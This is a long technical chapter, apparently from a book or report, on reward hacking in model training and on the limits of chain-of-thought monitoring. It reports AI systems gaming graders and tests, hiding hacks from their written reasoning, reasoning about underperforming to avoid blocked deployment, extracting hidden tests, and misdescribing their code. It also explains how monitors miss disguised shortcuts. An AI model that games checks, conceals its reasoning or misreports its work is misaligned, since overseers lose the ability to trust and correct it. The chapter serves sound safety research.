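A designer can rarely remove every false acceptance, but can still remove the errors that a model can trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt in which researchers fine-tuned a yes-or-no judge on the tricks that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found tricks that fooled the hardened judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Repairs like this make evasion rarer and harder to find, though a stronger model may undo some of the gain.

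Designers can also keep the model from learning the behaviour in the first place. In Countdown-Code, removing the roughly 190 cheating demonstrations was enough, and it produced the highest true success rate of the remedies that Khalifa and colleagues compared, about 78%. This requires an accurate check of the true standard, but designers only have to run it once on a fixed set of solutions, which takes much less work than checking every attempt in training. Removing demonstrations can't stop a model from finding tricks on its own, as two of the eight models did.

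The most promising target is the average reward for evasion relative to honest work, because a designer can change both. Giving a model problems it can often solve raises the average reward for honest work, and in the example above this change alone reduced disguised shortcuts from 81% to below 1%. Occasionally using a better verifier lowers the average reward for evasion. When Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect checker for one training step in ten, runs that would otherwise have stalled recovered most of their accuracy. The "python" runs needed it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, but now with correct arithmetic.

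The hardest premise to break is that the training update treats a real solution and a disguised shortcut the same way when they get the same score. A penalty for moving away from the starting model slows the learning of both, and a single-number reward carries no information about how the attempt earned it. The update can treat them differently only if the verifier scores them differently, and to do that the verifier needs a record in which they differ.

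## What a monitor can learn from a model's trace

Suppose two attempts at a task leave identical records, but only one meets the true standard. A verifier that reads only the records has to treat both attempts the same way. It makes a false acceptance if it passes both and a false rejection if it rejects both. If it decides at random, both have the same chance of passing. A more intelligent verifier would do no better, because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the attempts.

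A run's trace is the record it leaves behind, which may include written reasoning, tool calls and output. Usually only some failing attempts leave the same trace as a successful attempt. A verifier that reads only the trace cannot tell these attempts from successful ones, so if it passes all successful work, it must pass them too. If they make up 30% of failing attempts, it will pass at least 30% of failing work. It can get below 30% only by rejecting some successful work or by reading a fuller record.

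In the vowel task, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't tell the counting program from the disguised lookup, because both explanations describe stepping through the letters. A monitor that also read the code could tell them apart immediately. But some of the information a monitor needs is hard to include in any trace.

### What a trace leaves out

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and does many internal calculations to produce each one. The trace contains only the tokens. A model multiplying 17 by 24 may write out the partial products, or it may write only 408, in which case the trace doesn't show how it got the answer.

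A trace may also miss the effects of an action. Suppose an agent, a model that acts through software tools, copies a company's files to a new server. The log contains the command and a message that the transfer finished, and it would look the same even if half the files arrived damaged. Designers can often detect such problems by checking the result directly, in this case by opening the files.

The reasons behind a choice are harder to recover. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is about the problem that it may not be. Baum argues that optimising a reward can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning. The update after a successful attempt makes everything the model wrote more likely, including the reasoning. If arguments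 that a safety rule doesn't apply tend to come before rewarded violations of that rule, training will make both more likely. A monitor would then read a plausible argument for an exception, with no mention of the reward that made such arguments common.

Designers can check whether a program counts vowels without knowing the model's hidden reasons for writing it, but those reasons matter when they want to predict what the model will do in a new setting, as with the reward seekers described earlier.

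### How much the reasoning can add

Traces are seldom completely uninformative, and a monitor can usually do somewhat better than guess. Anwar and colleagues derived a limit on how much better. Their account uses four quantities:

- X is the prompt.
- Z is the reasoning the model writes.
- O is the output, such as a program.
- Y is the property that the monitor tries to predict, such as whether the program hard-codes the answers to the tests.

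A model takes a prompt X, generates reasoning Z, and then produces an output O based on both. The property Y depends only on the prompt and the output. The monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning, and has to predict Y without seeing the output.

Anwar and colleagues compare an ideal monitor of this kind with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. An ideal monitor knows exactly how likely each output is, given what it has read, and how to judge each output. The uplift δ is the accuracy of the monitor that reads the reasoning minus the accuracy of the one that doesn't, and it satisfies

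0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)).

I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. It measures how much uncertainty about the property disappears when the monitor reads the reasoning:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z).

H is the entropy, the average of −log(probability). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69 nats.

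The bound makes sense because the reasoning can improve a guess about Y only by changing the probabilities assigned to Y. The mutual information is the average KL divergence between those probabilities after reading the reasoning and before, and Pinsker's inequality limits how much they can differ when the divergence is small.

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats about the property, the bound is √0.04, or 0.2, so a monitor that was right 60% of the time from the prompt alone could reach at most 80%. Even this overstates the possible gain. If the odds start out even, for example, 0.02 nats can raise accuracy only from 50% to about 60%. At zero nats the bound is exact, and the reasoning adds nothing to the monitor's accuracy.

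The four passing programs from the vowel task illustrate this: two were counting programs, one was an open lookup and one was a disguised lookup. Suppose this is the model's usual mix of passing programs, and let Y be whether a program is a lookup. From the prompt alone, the monitor is right half the time. If it also reads the reasoning, it recognises the open lookup. The other three explanations look the same, so its best guess is that all three programs count, which is right for two of them. Its accuracy rises to 75%, an uplift of 0.25. The reasoning removes 0.22 of the 0.69 nats of uncertainty about Y, and the bound on uplift for that reduction is 0.66.

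If training turns the open lookup into a second disguised one, all four explanations look the same, the mutual information is zero, and the monitor's accuracy falls back to 50%. The model still takes as many shortcuts as before. Uplift therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and training can change it.

### Reasoning can be informative about the wrong thing

One might expect that a monitor can rely on reasoning as long as the reasoning really shapes the output. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary in one sense but not sufficient. Because the property depends only on the prompt and the output, the information divides into two parts:

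I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The information the reasoning reveals about the output is the sum of what it reveals about the property and what it reveals about the output's other features. Neither part can be negative, so if the reasoning reveals nothing about the output, it reveals nothing about the property either, and the monitor gains nothing by reading it.

But all the information may be in the last term. Suppose the reasoning determines only whether a variable is called "count" or "total". The model uses each name half the time, and lookups are equally common with both. The reasoning then provides 0.69 nats of information about the program and none about whether it cheats.

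Reasoning can also be informative without having contributed to the answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that an explanation made up afterwards, or one that quotes part of the output, has positive mutual information with the output. Such an explanation may be useful to a monitor, but that doesn't prove the model reached its answer that way.

The framework covers only properties of the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies when the monitor is meant to detect a property of the model itself, such as awareness of its situation. The same uncertainty applies to the motives discussed above.

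Reading the reasoning helps a great deal in practice, even when the property depends only on the prompt and the output. In that case, an ideal monitor that reads the output can't do worse than one that reads the reasoning instead. But real monitors have limited ability, and a sentence describing a shortcut is much easier to understand than the code that carries it out. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out this advantage. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking while they trained a more advanced model on coding tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it could read only the actions and outputs.

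### Why real monitors fall short of the ideal

We can think of a real monitor as doing two things. It works out from the reasoning what the model is likely to produce, and it judges whether such an output has the property. Anwar and colleagues show that mistakes at these steps add up. If ε is the average KL divergence between the ideal monitor's predictions and the real monitor's, then

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2ε), and ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error.

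The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges an output it already knows. If the two add up to 0.02 nats, the real monitor's accuracy may be as much as 20 percentage points below the ideal monitor's.

Suppose the disguised explanations in the vowel task always used a phrase that honest ones never used. An ideal monitor would use this pattern to predict a lookup whenever the phrase appeared. A monitor that accepted the explanation as written would predict a counting program, and its mistake would be part of the information gap. A different monitor would make an elicitation error if it correctly predicted a program that returns 3 for "banana" but judged this a reasonable way to handle a special case.

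Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and the outputs that followed. To reduce the elicitation error, they can use a more capable monitor, give it more time to think or find better ways to ask for the judgment they want. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have only a limited ability to hide messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. They count cases in which misleading rationalisations distracted a monitor as elicitation errors.

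If a model learned to write in a private code, the information gap could become the larger problem, and the model itself would be the best reader of the code. When a model monitors its own reasoning, the information gap is zero by definition, because the monitor's predictions of the output are the model's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain why, in an experiment by Stickland and Korbak, a model trained to hide its reasoning was its own best monitor. But self-monitoring doesn't remove the elicitation error, and designers would have to rely on the judgment of the model they were checking.

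Even the ideal monitor misses the original disguised lookup, because its explanation is the same as an honest one. So when a monitor misses cheating, a developer needs to know whether the reasoning contained a clue. A rough test is to train the monitor on the model's outputs. If accuracy improves, the clue was there. Otherwise it may be missing, and the developer should consider giving the monitor the code as well.

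### The Gemini training run

Training can remove information from a model's reasoning, as it did in the Gemini run described earlier. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) attribute this to an accident in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

The percentages in Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, are easy to misread because they measure different things.

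| Change during training | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | Frequency of hacking-related terms, relative to its earlier level |
| Up 26% | Features of solutions that go with reward hacking, relative to their earlier level |
| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention |

The last row is a share of the hacks, not of all attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model hacked. The 61% is a fall in the vocabulary Google measured, not in the number of hacks the model openly discussed. A rough calculation suggests that this number fell much less. Suppose the same number of attempts produced 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, a 26% rise that matches the rise in the features associated with hacks. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by 10%. For mentioned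 hacks to have fallen by 61%, the total number of hacks would have had to drop by about 45%, which is hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in their associated features.

The calculation is only approximate, because it relies on features of solutions rather than a count of hacks. But it suggests that the model kept disclosing most of its hacks, using fewer of the obvious words. A monitor that searched for those words would have recorded a large improvement, while one that understood the reasoning would have recorded a small one. Over the same period, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

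At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly 64% of the hacks, so it remained useful to a monitor, and an open admission was as good a reason for suspicion as before. But a clean trace, one that doesn't mention hacking, became weaker evidence that an attempt was honest. Suppose that one attempt in ten is a hack and that honest attempts never mention hacking. If 11.2% of hacks go unmentioned, an attempt with a clean trace has a 1.2% chance of being a hack. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%.

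The model mentioned hacking at a steady rate in Google's comparison run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about the rise in unmentioned hacks, since the comparison concerns how often the model mentioned hacking. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

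Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues also studied a model trained on hard mathematics problems with a checker that accepted any negative answer. The model's reasoning became misleading even though no monitor affected the reward. It wrote what looked like genuine working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave a negative answer to exploit the loophole.

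### When hard tasks force reasoning onto the page

A counterargument is that models often need to reason in writing. A standard language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of the reasoning behind a sufficiently difficult action should therefore appear in the trace, even if the model would benefit from hiding it.

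Anwar and colleagues cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues that found monitoring more effective on tasks that require written reasoning. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) also reports that monitoring remains effective when a task needs multi-step reasoning. The need to write out reasoning on such tasks is probably the best reason to trust a monitor that reads it, because that need doesn't depend on the model being honest.

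The argument guarantees only that when a model needs its reasoning to solve a task, the reasoning carries information about the output. As the variable names showed, that information needn't concern the property the monitor is looking for. The difficulty of the misconduct also matters more than the difficulty of the task. A model needs no long calculation to return 3 for "banana" when the prompt gives the answer, and in the mathematics experiment it could exploit the loophole just by giving a negative number. It could show honest work in its reasoning and still take the shortcut without mentioning it. Secretly sabotaging a large software project over several days would take far more planning. The argument therefore holds better for elaborate schemes than for the simple shortcuts that are common in training.

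The protection also depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and this is increasing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the first stage of training aims to reduce it. So the ordinary way of making models more capable also seems to reduce their need to write out their reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect.

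A change of this kind caused controversy before the study appeared. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. If a model can repeat internal calculations before it writes the next token, the assumption of a fixed number of steps no longer holds. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, wrote that safety researchers believed Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described Astra as a better performer that could be harder to monitor. These press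 accounts don't measure how much of Astra's reasoning goes unwritten.

Government testers see a similar trend across models. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 25 experts and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. The institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. It defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable by reading its actions, its reasoning or both. By this definition, a model that wrote down little of its reasoning could still be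 monitorable if its actions revealed what it was doing.

### How well models control what they write

Even a model that has to write down its reasoning might leave out the incriminating parts. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can control what they write in their reasoning when asked. The models had to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. The models followed instructions about their final outputs much more reliably.

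OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents this limitation as reassuring. A model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning would probably have trouble keeping a plan out of it. But the test measures how well a model controls its reasoning when told to, and training can change the reasoning without any instruction. Google's account doesn't suggest that anyone told the Gemini model to avoid hacking-related terms, yet it came to use them much less. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* says that low control doesn't guarantee good monitorability, which direct training pressure on the reasoning could still undermine, and that nobody has yet explained why the control scores are so low.

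Not every model scores low. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, stronger than any current model's, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Cheng also finds that Gemini models in general, including weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will have the weak control that Chen and colleagues found in others.

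The evidence on how training affects control is mixed. In a discussion of the March paper, one of its authors apparently wrote that Chen and colleagues had shown that more reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks reduces control. The commenter hypothesized that this was why recent Claude models had less control than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning might have been under direct pressure in training. But in November Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the model or the kind of task. Until researchers know what determines whether training increases or reduces control, developers would have to measure it again after each round of training. OpenAI announced in March that it would track control in its own models from GPT-5.4 onward.

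Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They call unwritten reasoning ability and control over reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, and these can differ considerably from monitorability itself. A model may still write down something it could have worked out silently, or use a word it could have left out. Google's measure, the share of hacks that the model's reasoning doesn't mention, is closer to what a developer needs to know because it measures what the model actually omitted. To calculate that share, someone has to find the hacks without relying on the reasoning.

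## What changes when the model knows the verifier's rules

Even a model with perfect control over its reasoning would need to know which words a monitor looks for before it could avoid them. Developers may state a verifier's rules in the prompt or in training documents, or the model may infer them from the verdicts on thousands of its own attempts. The model need not think about the rules to infer them this way, because training can give it habits that satisfy the verifier even if it can't describe them.

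### Why stating the rules cuts both ways

A model that knows the verifier's rules can more easily find errors in the check. In the vowel task, the prompt includes the two visible tests, and without them the model could hardly write a lookup for "banana" and "sky". But the model also learns from the rules what the designers want. If the prompt doesn't say that a medical answer should include the dose, the model will often leave it out, and it won't be able to tell from a lower score what was missing.

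Both effects appear in the earlier formula for a long training run, p ∝ p₀ × exp(r/β), because a description of the rules can change both a behaviour's starting frequency p₀ and its average reward r. Suppose honest work makes up 90% of attempts, β is 0.1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. A shortcut that the model tries once in a million attempts would need to earn 0.1 × ln(0.90/0.000001), or 1.37, more than honest work to overtake it, which is impossible on this scale. If a description of the rules leads the model to try the shortcut once in a hundred attempts, the required advantage falls to 0.45. But the same description may also help the model do the task properly. If it raises the average reward for honest work from 0.3 to 0.8, a shortcut that earns 0.9 is only 0.1 ahead, and honest work remains more common.

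Whether knowing the rules leads a model to do the task or evade the verifier depends largely on whether the rules state the true standard or a stand-in for it. Suppose the designers want a program that counts the vowels in any word. If the rule is "return the right number of vowels for every word", a model that fully complies has written that program. But if the rule is "return 3 for 'banana' and 0 for 'sky'", the model can fully comply with a lookup table that contains only those two answers.

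Real rubrics mix criteria that would improve a model's answer if it knew them with criteria that would only change its wording. Yang and colleagues reprint a rubric for a question about the ages at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the answer to give the peak age as 2 to 3 years, and a model that knew this would give a better answer. Another requires each of two synonymous medical terms to appear at least twice, which would lead a model that knew it to repeat itself.

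Developers train models on written specifications because a specification can describe the true standard more fully than a score can. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. But the grader that applies a specification still makes errors, and a model may learn about those errors separately.

### What models do when someone tells them

Anwar and colleagues tested how models respond to a description of their own reward. The reward, which they designed, favored reasoning that makes the output easier to predict, and they worried it might lead a model to copy its answer into its reasoning. They did not see this in training. They suggest that models tend to use reasoning to work step by step, and that a model hasn't fully settled on its output while still reasoning.

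When models were told how the reward worked, the share of reasoning that contained repeated copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1% under one prompt and 26.0% under another. The share that a judge considered deliberate gaming stayed near 1%.

The result shows that models can act on a description of a reward and that the wording matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that they will evade a verifier. A monitor that finds the whole program copied into the reasoning can check it for hard-coded answers, so the copying may even help. The copying is a problem only if the designers also want the reasoning to show how the model reached its answer. The 1% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model that copies its answer to follow the prompt may write the same text as one that copies it to collect the reward.

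Telling a model what a test is for can also have a large effect on its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six did worse in these OpenAI safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the score substantially.

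SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings. It succeeded only 18% of the time when told that the test checked its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A plausible explanation is that a model watching for planted instructions treats a real warning as one of them. Stating the correct objective improved behaviour because that objective was close to the true standard. But the 92% score doesn't show that the model would respect warnings if it hadn't been told that the test checked for this.

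*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment using a honeypot, a test environment built to tempt models into cheating. peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 may be consistent with the finding that merely announcing an evaluation changes little, because a line about measuring behaviour also hints at the objective. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

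Fable 5.2 was still dishonest in some settings. It exploited a weak grader on an ordinary programming task. In some other runs, it described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, so convincingly that when the grader flagged cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong.

### Inferring the rules from verdicts

A model in training often has to discover a grader's preferences by trial. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long this takes by planting the preferences themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the score

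planted score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. With two sets of tasks, one in medicine and one in following instructions, this made eight runs.

The researchers recorded the two parts of the score separately, so they could estimate when exploitation began. Their estimate was the first step at which the bonus added enough to the average score and enough high-scoring answers had the feature. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

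They also asked the untrained model directly to produce each feature, which makes it possible to compare telling a model the rule with letting it find the rule out.

| Planted preference | Success when told | Start of exploitation in training on instruction-following tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 100% | step 116 |
| Phrase of blessing | 98.7% | did not appear |
| Self-praise | 95% | step 478 |
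| Particular format | 66% | step 301 |

Hiding the preference delayed its exploitation, since the model could produce most of these features immediately when asked. For blessings, hiding the preference seems to have prevented exploitation for the whole run. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in these tasks for the model to find, and that it might have found it with longer training.

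The model found a preference sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On the instruction-following tasks, the model began to pick up preferences for features with ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. Higher ratios also went with earlier starts on the medical tasks. Training on the honest part of the score probably made features that accompanied good answers more common before the bonus had much influence. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that triggers accompanying poor answers could fade if they were rare.

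The harm was considerable even though discovery came late. The model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without a planted preference.

Larger models sometimes reason about the rules explicitly. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that during part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, the model wrote more and more about how its environment might grade, reward or oversee it. It wrote about possible hidden tests and sometimes searched its environment for a grader. The share of alignment-test samples in which it recognised the test as such rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests.

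In one version of a test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another version that scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

A model can think about a grader without beating it. The model's guesses about what earned reward became more varied, and some were wrong. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before, but successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments. A model may not need to see the grader's verdicts to make such guesses, because its habits are evidence about the reward that produced them. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* lists cases in which a model used its own behaviour to infer what training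 had rewarded.

### Errors in the grader and errors in the rubric

Most verifiers were not built to be exploited, so the rules a model infers from them are harder to identify. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this problem by examining the credits that graders wrongly gave during training. On science questions, the share of the weak grader's new credits that were wrong rose from 63% to 75%, a smaller rise than on the medical questions described earlier. The strong grader's share showed no upward trend in either subject. When larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the weak medical grader, the share rose about as much as it had with the original 7-billion-parameter model.

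The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose but not how often to take it. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In 29.4%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. So the models seem to have found more opportunities to benefit from familiar kinds of leniency rather than new ways to fool the grader.

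Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a way to compare what a model has learned from verdicts with what it would do if it could read the rubric. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and collect its answers. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

The gap is averaged per token. A gap of zero means that reading the rubric doesn't change how likely the answers are, and a gap of −0.10 means that a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. Under the strong graders, the gap kept closing until the end of training. Under the weak graders, it came closest to zero partway through, then levelled off or widened again while the training score continued to rise. By then the model had stopped moving toward the written rubric and was increasingly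 learning the grader's version of it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the score from the panel of stronger judges (0.91 to 0.97). The two reached their best values within 100 training steps of each other, so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training without running the stronger judges. But the gap measures progress toward the rubric, so it would not reveal whether the rubric itself was poor.

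Training with the strong grader exposed this problem. As described earlier, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the competing answers, so most of the disagreement must come from what the rubric rewards. Judges without a rubric can overlook missing content, and their preference isn't the true standard either. But they also found the trained model's answers less factually correct, which no designer would have wanted.

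Grader errors and rubric errors need different fixes. A more accurate grader would stop giving credit for partly met criteria. But if the rubric valued completeness and ignored accuracy, that grader would also reward long, complete answers more reliably, even when they were inaccurate. Fixing that requires adding accuracy to the rubric. Showing the model the rubric would help it satisfy the criteria as written, which is useful when the grader is lenient but possibly harmful when the criteria are wrong.

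### What happens when criteria drop out at random

Yang and colleagues suspected that models exploit rubrics partly because the same criteria count at every training step. Many criteria are generic, such as requiring a well-organised answer, so one template can earn credit on thousands of prompts. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step but always keeps at least three. It scores all attempts at the same prompt on the same remaining criteria.

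Grading on a random subset of a rubric's criteria generally doesn't lower the average score a shortcut earns. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an answer meets seven of them, for a full score of 0.7. If the grader counts only five criteria chosen at random, the score can be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.0, but the average is still 0.7.

With unequal weights, dividing by the total weight of the remaining criteria can move the average slightly. Within a group of attempts, however, this divisor is the same for everyone and cancels when GRPO computes the advantage. Yang and colleagues therefore analyse the advantage before any division. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let d be 1 or 0, depending on whether the attempt meets the criterion, minus the share of the group that meets it. With the full rubric, the attempt's advantage u is the sum of w × d over all criteria. If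 each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

average advantage = (1 − f) × u

variance = f × (1 − f) × the sum of w² × d².

The first line shows that dropout shrinks every attempt's average advantage by the same proportion, so a shortcut that scored better than honest work still does so on average. A model that knew the full rubric and the dropout rate would still do best by satisfying the same criteria as before, including any that the grader credits too easily. Rubric Dropout is therefore not a way to keep useful rules secret.

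Dropping criteria at random can affect learning by adding noise to each attempt's advantage. Suppose one attempt beats the group average by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average advantage of 2. The first gets either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. The second usually gets something in between, with a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than broad improvements, although they describe this as intuition and not an established mechanism.

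A second possibility involves GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which their calculation leaves out. Suppose one attempt meets a criterion that all the others miss, and the group ties on everything else. With half the criteria dropped, the advantages are zero half the time and their usual size otherwise, so they average 50% of normal. If the attempt instead meets four criteria that all the others miss, the advantages are zero only when all four are dropped, which happens one time in sixteen. Otherwise, the division restores them to full size, so they average about 94% of normal. Dropout can therefore change the average training update even when it doesn't change the average reward. Nobody has measured how much of the method's benefit comes from this.

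Both explanations could hold even if the broad improvement were not genuine. A template that satisfies four generic criteria would also keep its 94%. Yang and colleagues noticed that near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, and also tested a version that drops similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them together removes all three half the time.

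The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger second judge. Without dropout, the second judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the second judge's average score late in training, on questions outside the training set.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
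|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline in scores, since the best scores during training were similar with and without it. The largest science model lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and still lost 16.4 points with 50% dropout. We would expect this from a method that leaves the average reward unchanged and makes shortcuts slower to learn. The largest medical model scored slightly lower with 60% dropout than with none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

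The science results are more convincing than the medical ones. Almost every figure in the table comes from a single training run, and when Yang and colleagues repeated one of the medical settings, the score changed substantially. The 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The repetition also casts some doubt on block dropout, which beat independent dropout by 2.8 points in the pair of runs that the researchers compare but lost by 1.1 in the earlier pair. Block dropout won in the other five settings.

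### What secrecy can protect

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a cipher is slow and expensive. Applied to verifiers, this principle suggests that designers should assume the model will learn how the check works, and should keep secret only details they can change easily, such as the inputs to the next test.

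A fixed set of hidden tests is a poor secret to rely on if its verdicts determine the reward. Each pass or fail can reveal up to one bit of information about the tests. A run of 128,000 attempts, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, could therefore reveal up to 128,000 bits, while a rubric of 3,000 characters contains perhaps a few thousand. Training uses this information very inefficiently, which is why some of the planted preferences took hundreds of steps to find. But the tests become less secure as training continues, and designers can't easily tell how much about them remains hidden.

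A capable agent may also access the hidden tests directly. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Anyone relying on hidden tests therefore needs ordinary computer security to keep the model from accessing them.

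Tests are harder to evade when they are drawn at random after the model submits its work. Suppose a designer publishes a list of 10,000 words with their vowel counts and, once the model has submitted its program, tests it on three words chosen at random. A program that only stores the answers for 100 of the words has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. This holds even if the model knows the list and the procedure, as long as it can't predict the draw.

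When an accurate verifier can't practically be run on every attempt, random audits can use it on a share q of attempts and leave the rest to a weaker verifier. If the weaker verifier always passes a disguised shortcut and the accurate one always rejects it, the shortcut's average reward falls from 1 to 1 − q. Honest work that succeeds 80% of the time then earns more than the shortcut only if audits cover more than 20% of attempts. If honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, audits must cover more than 70%.

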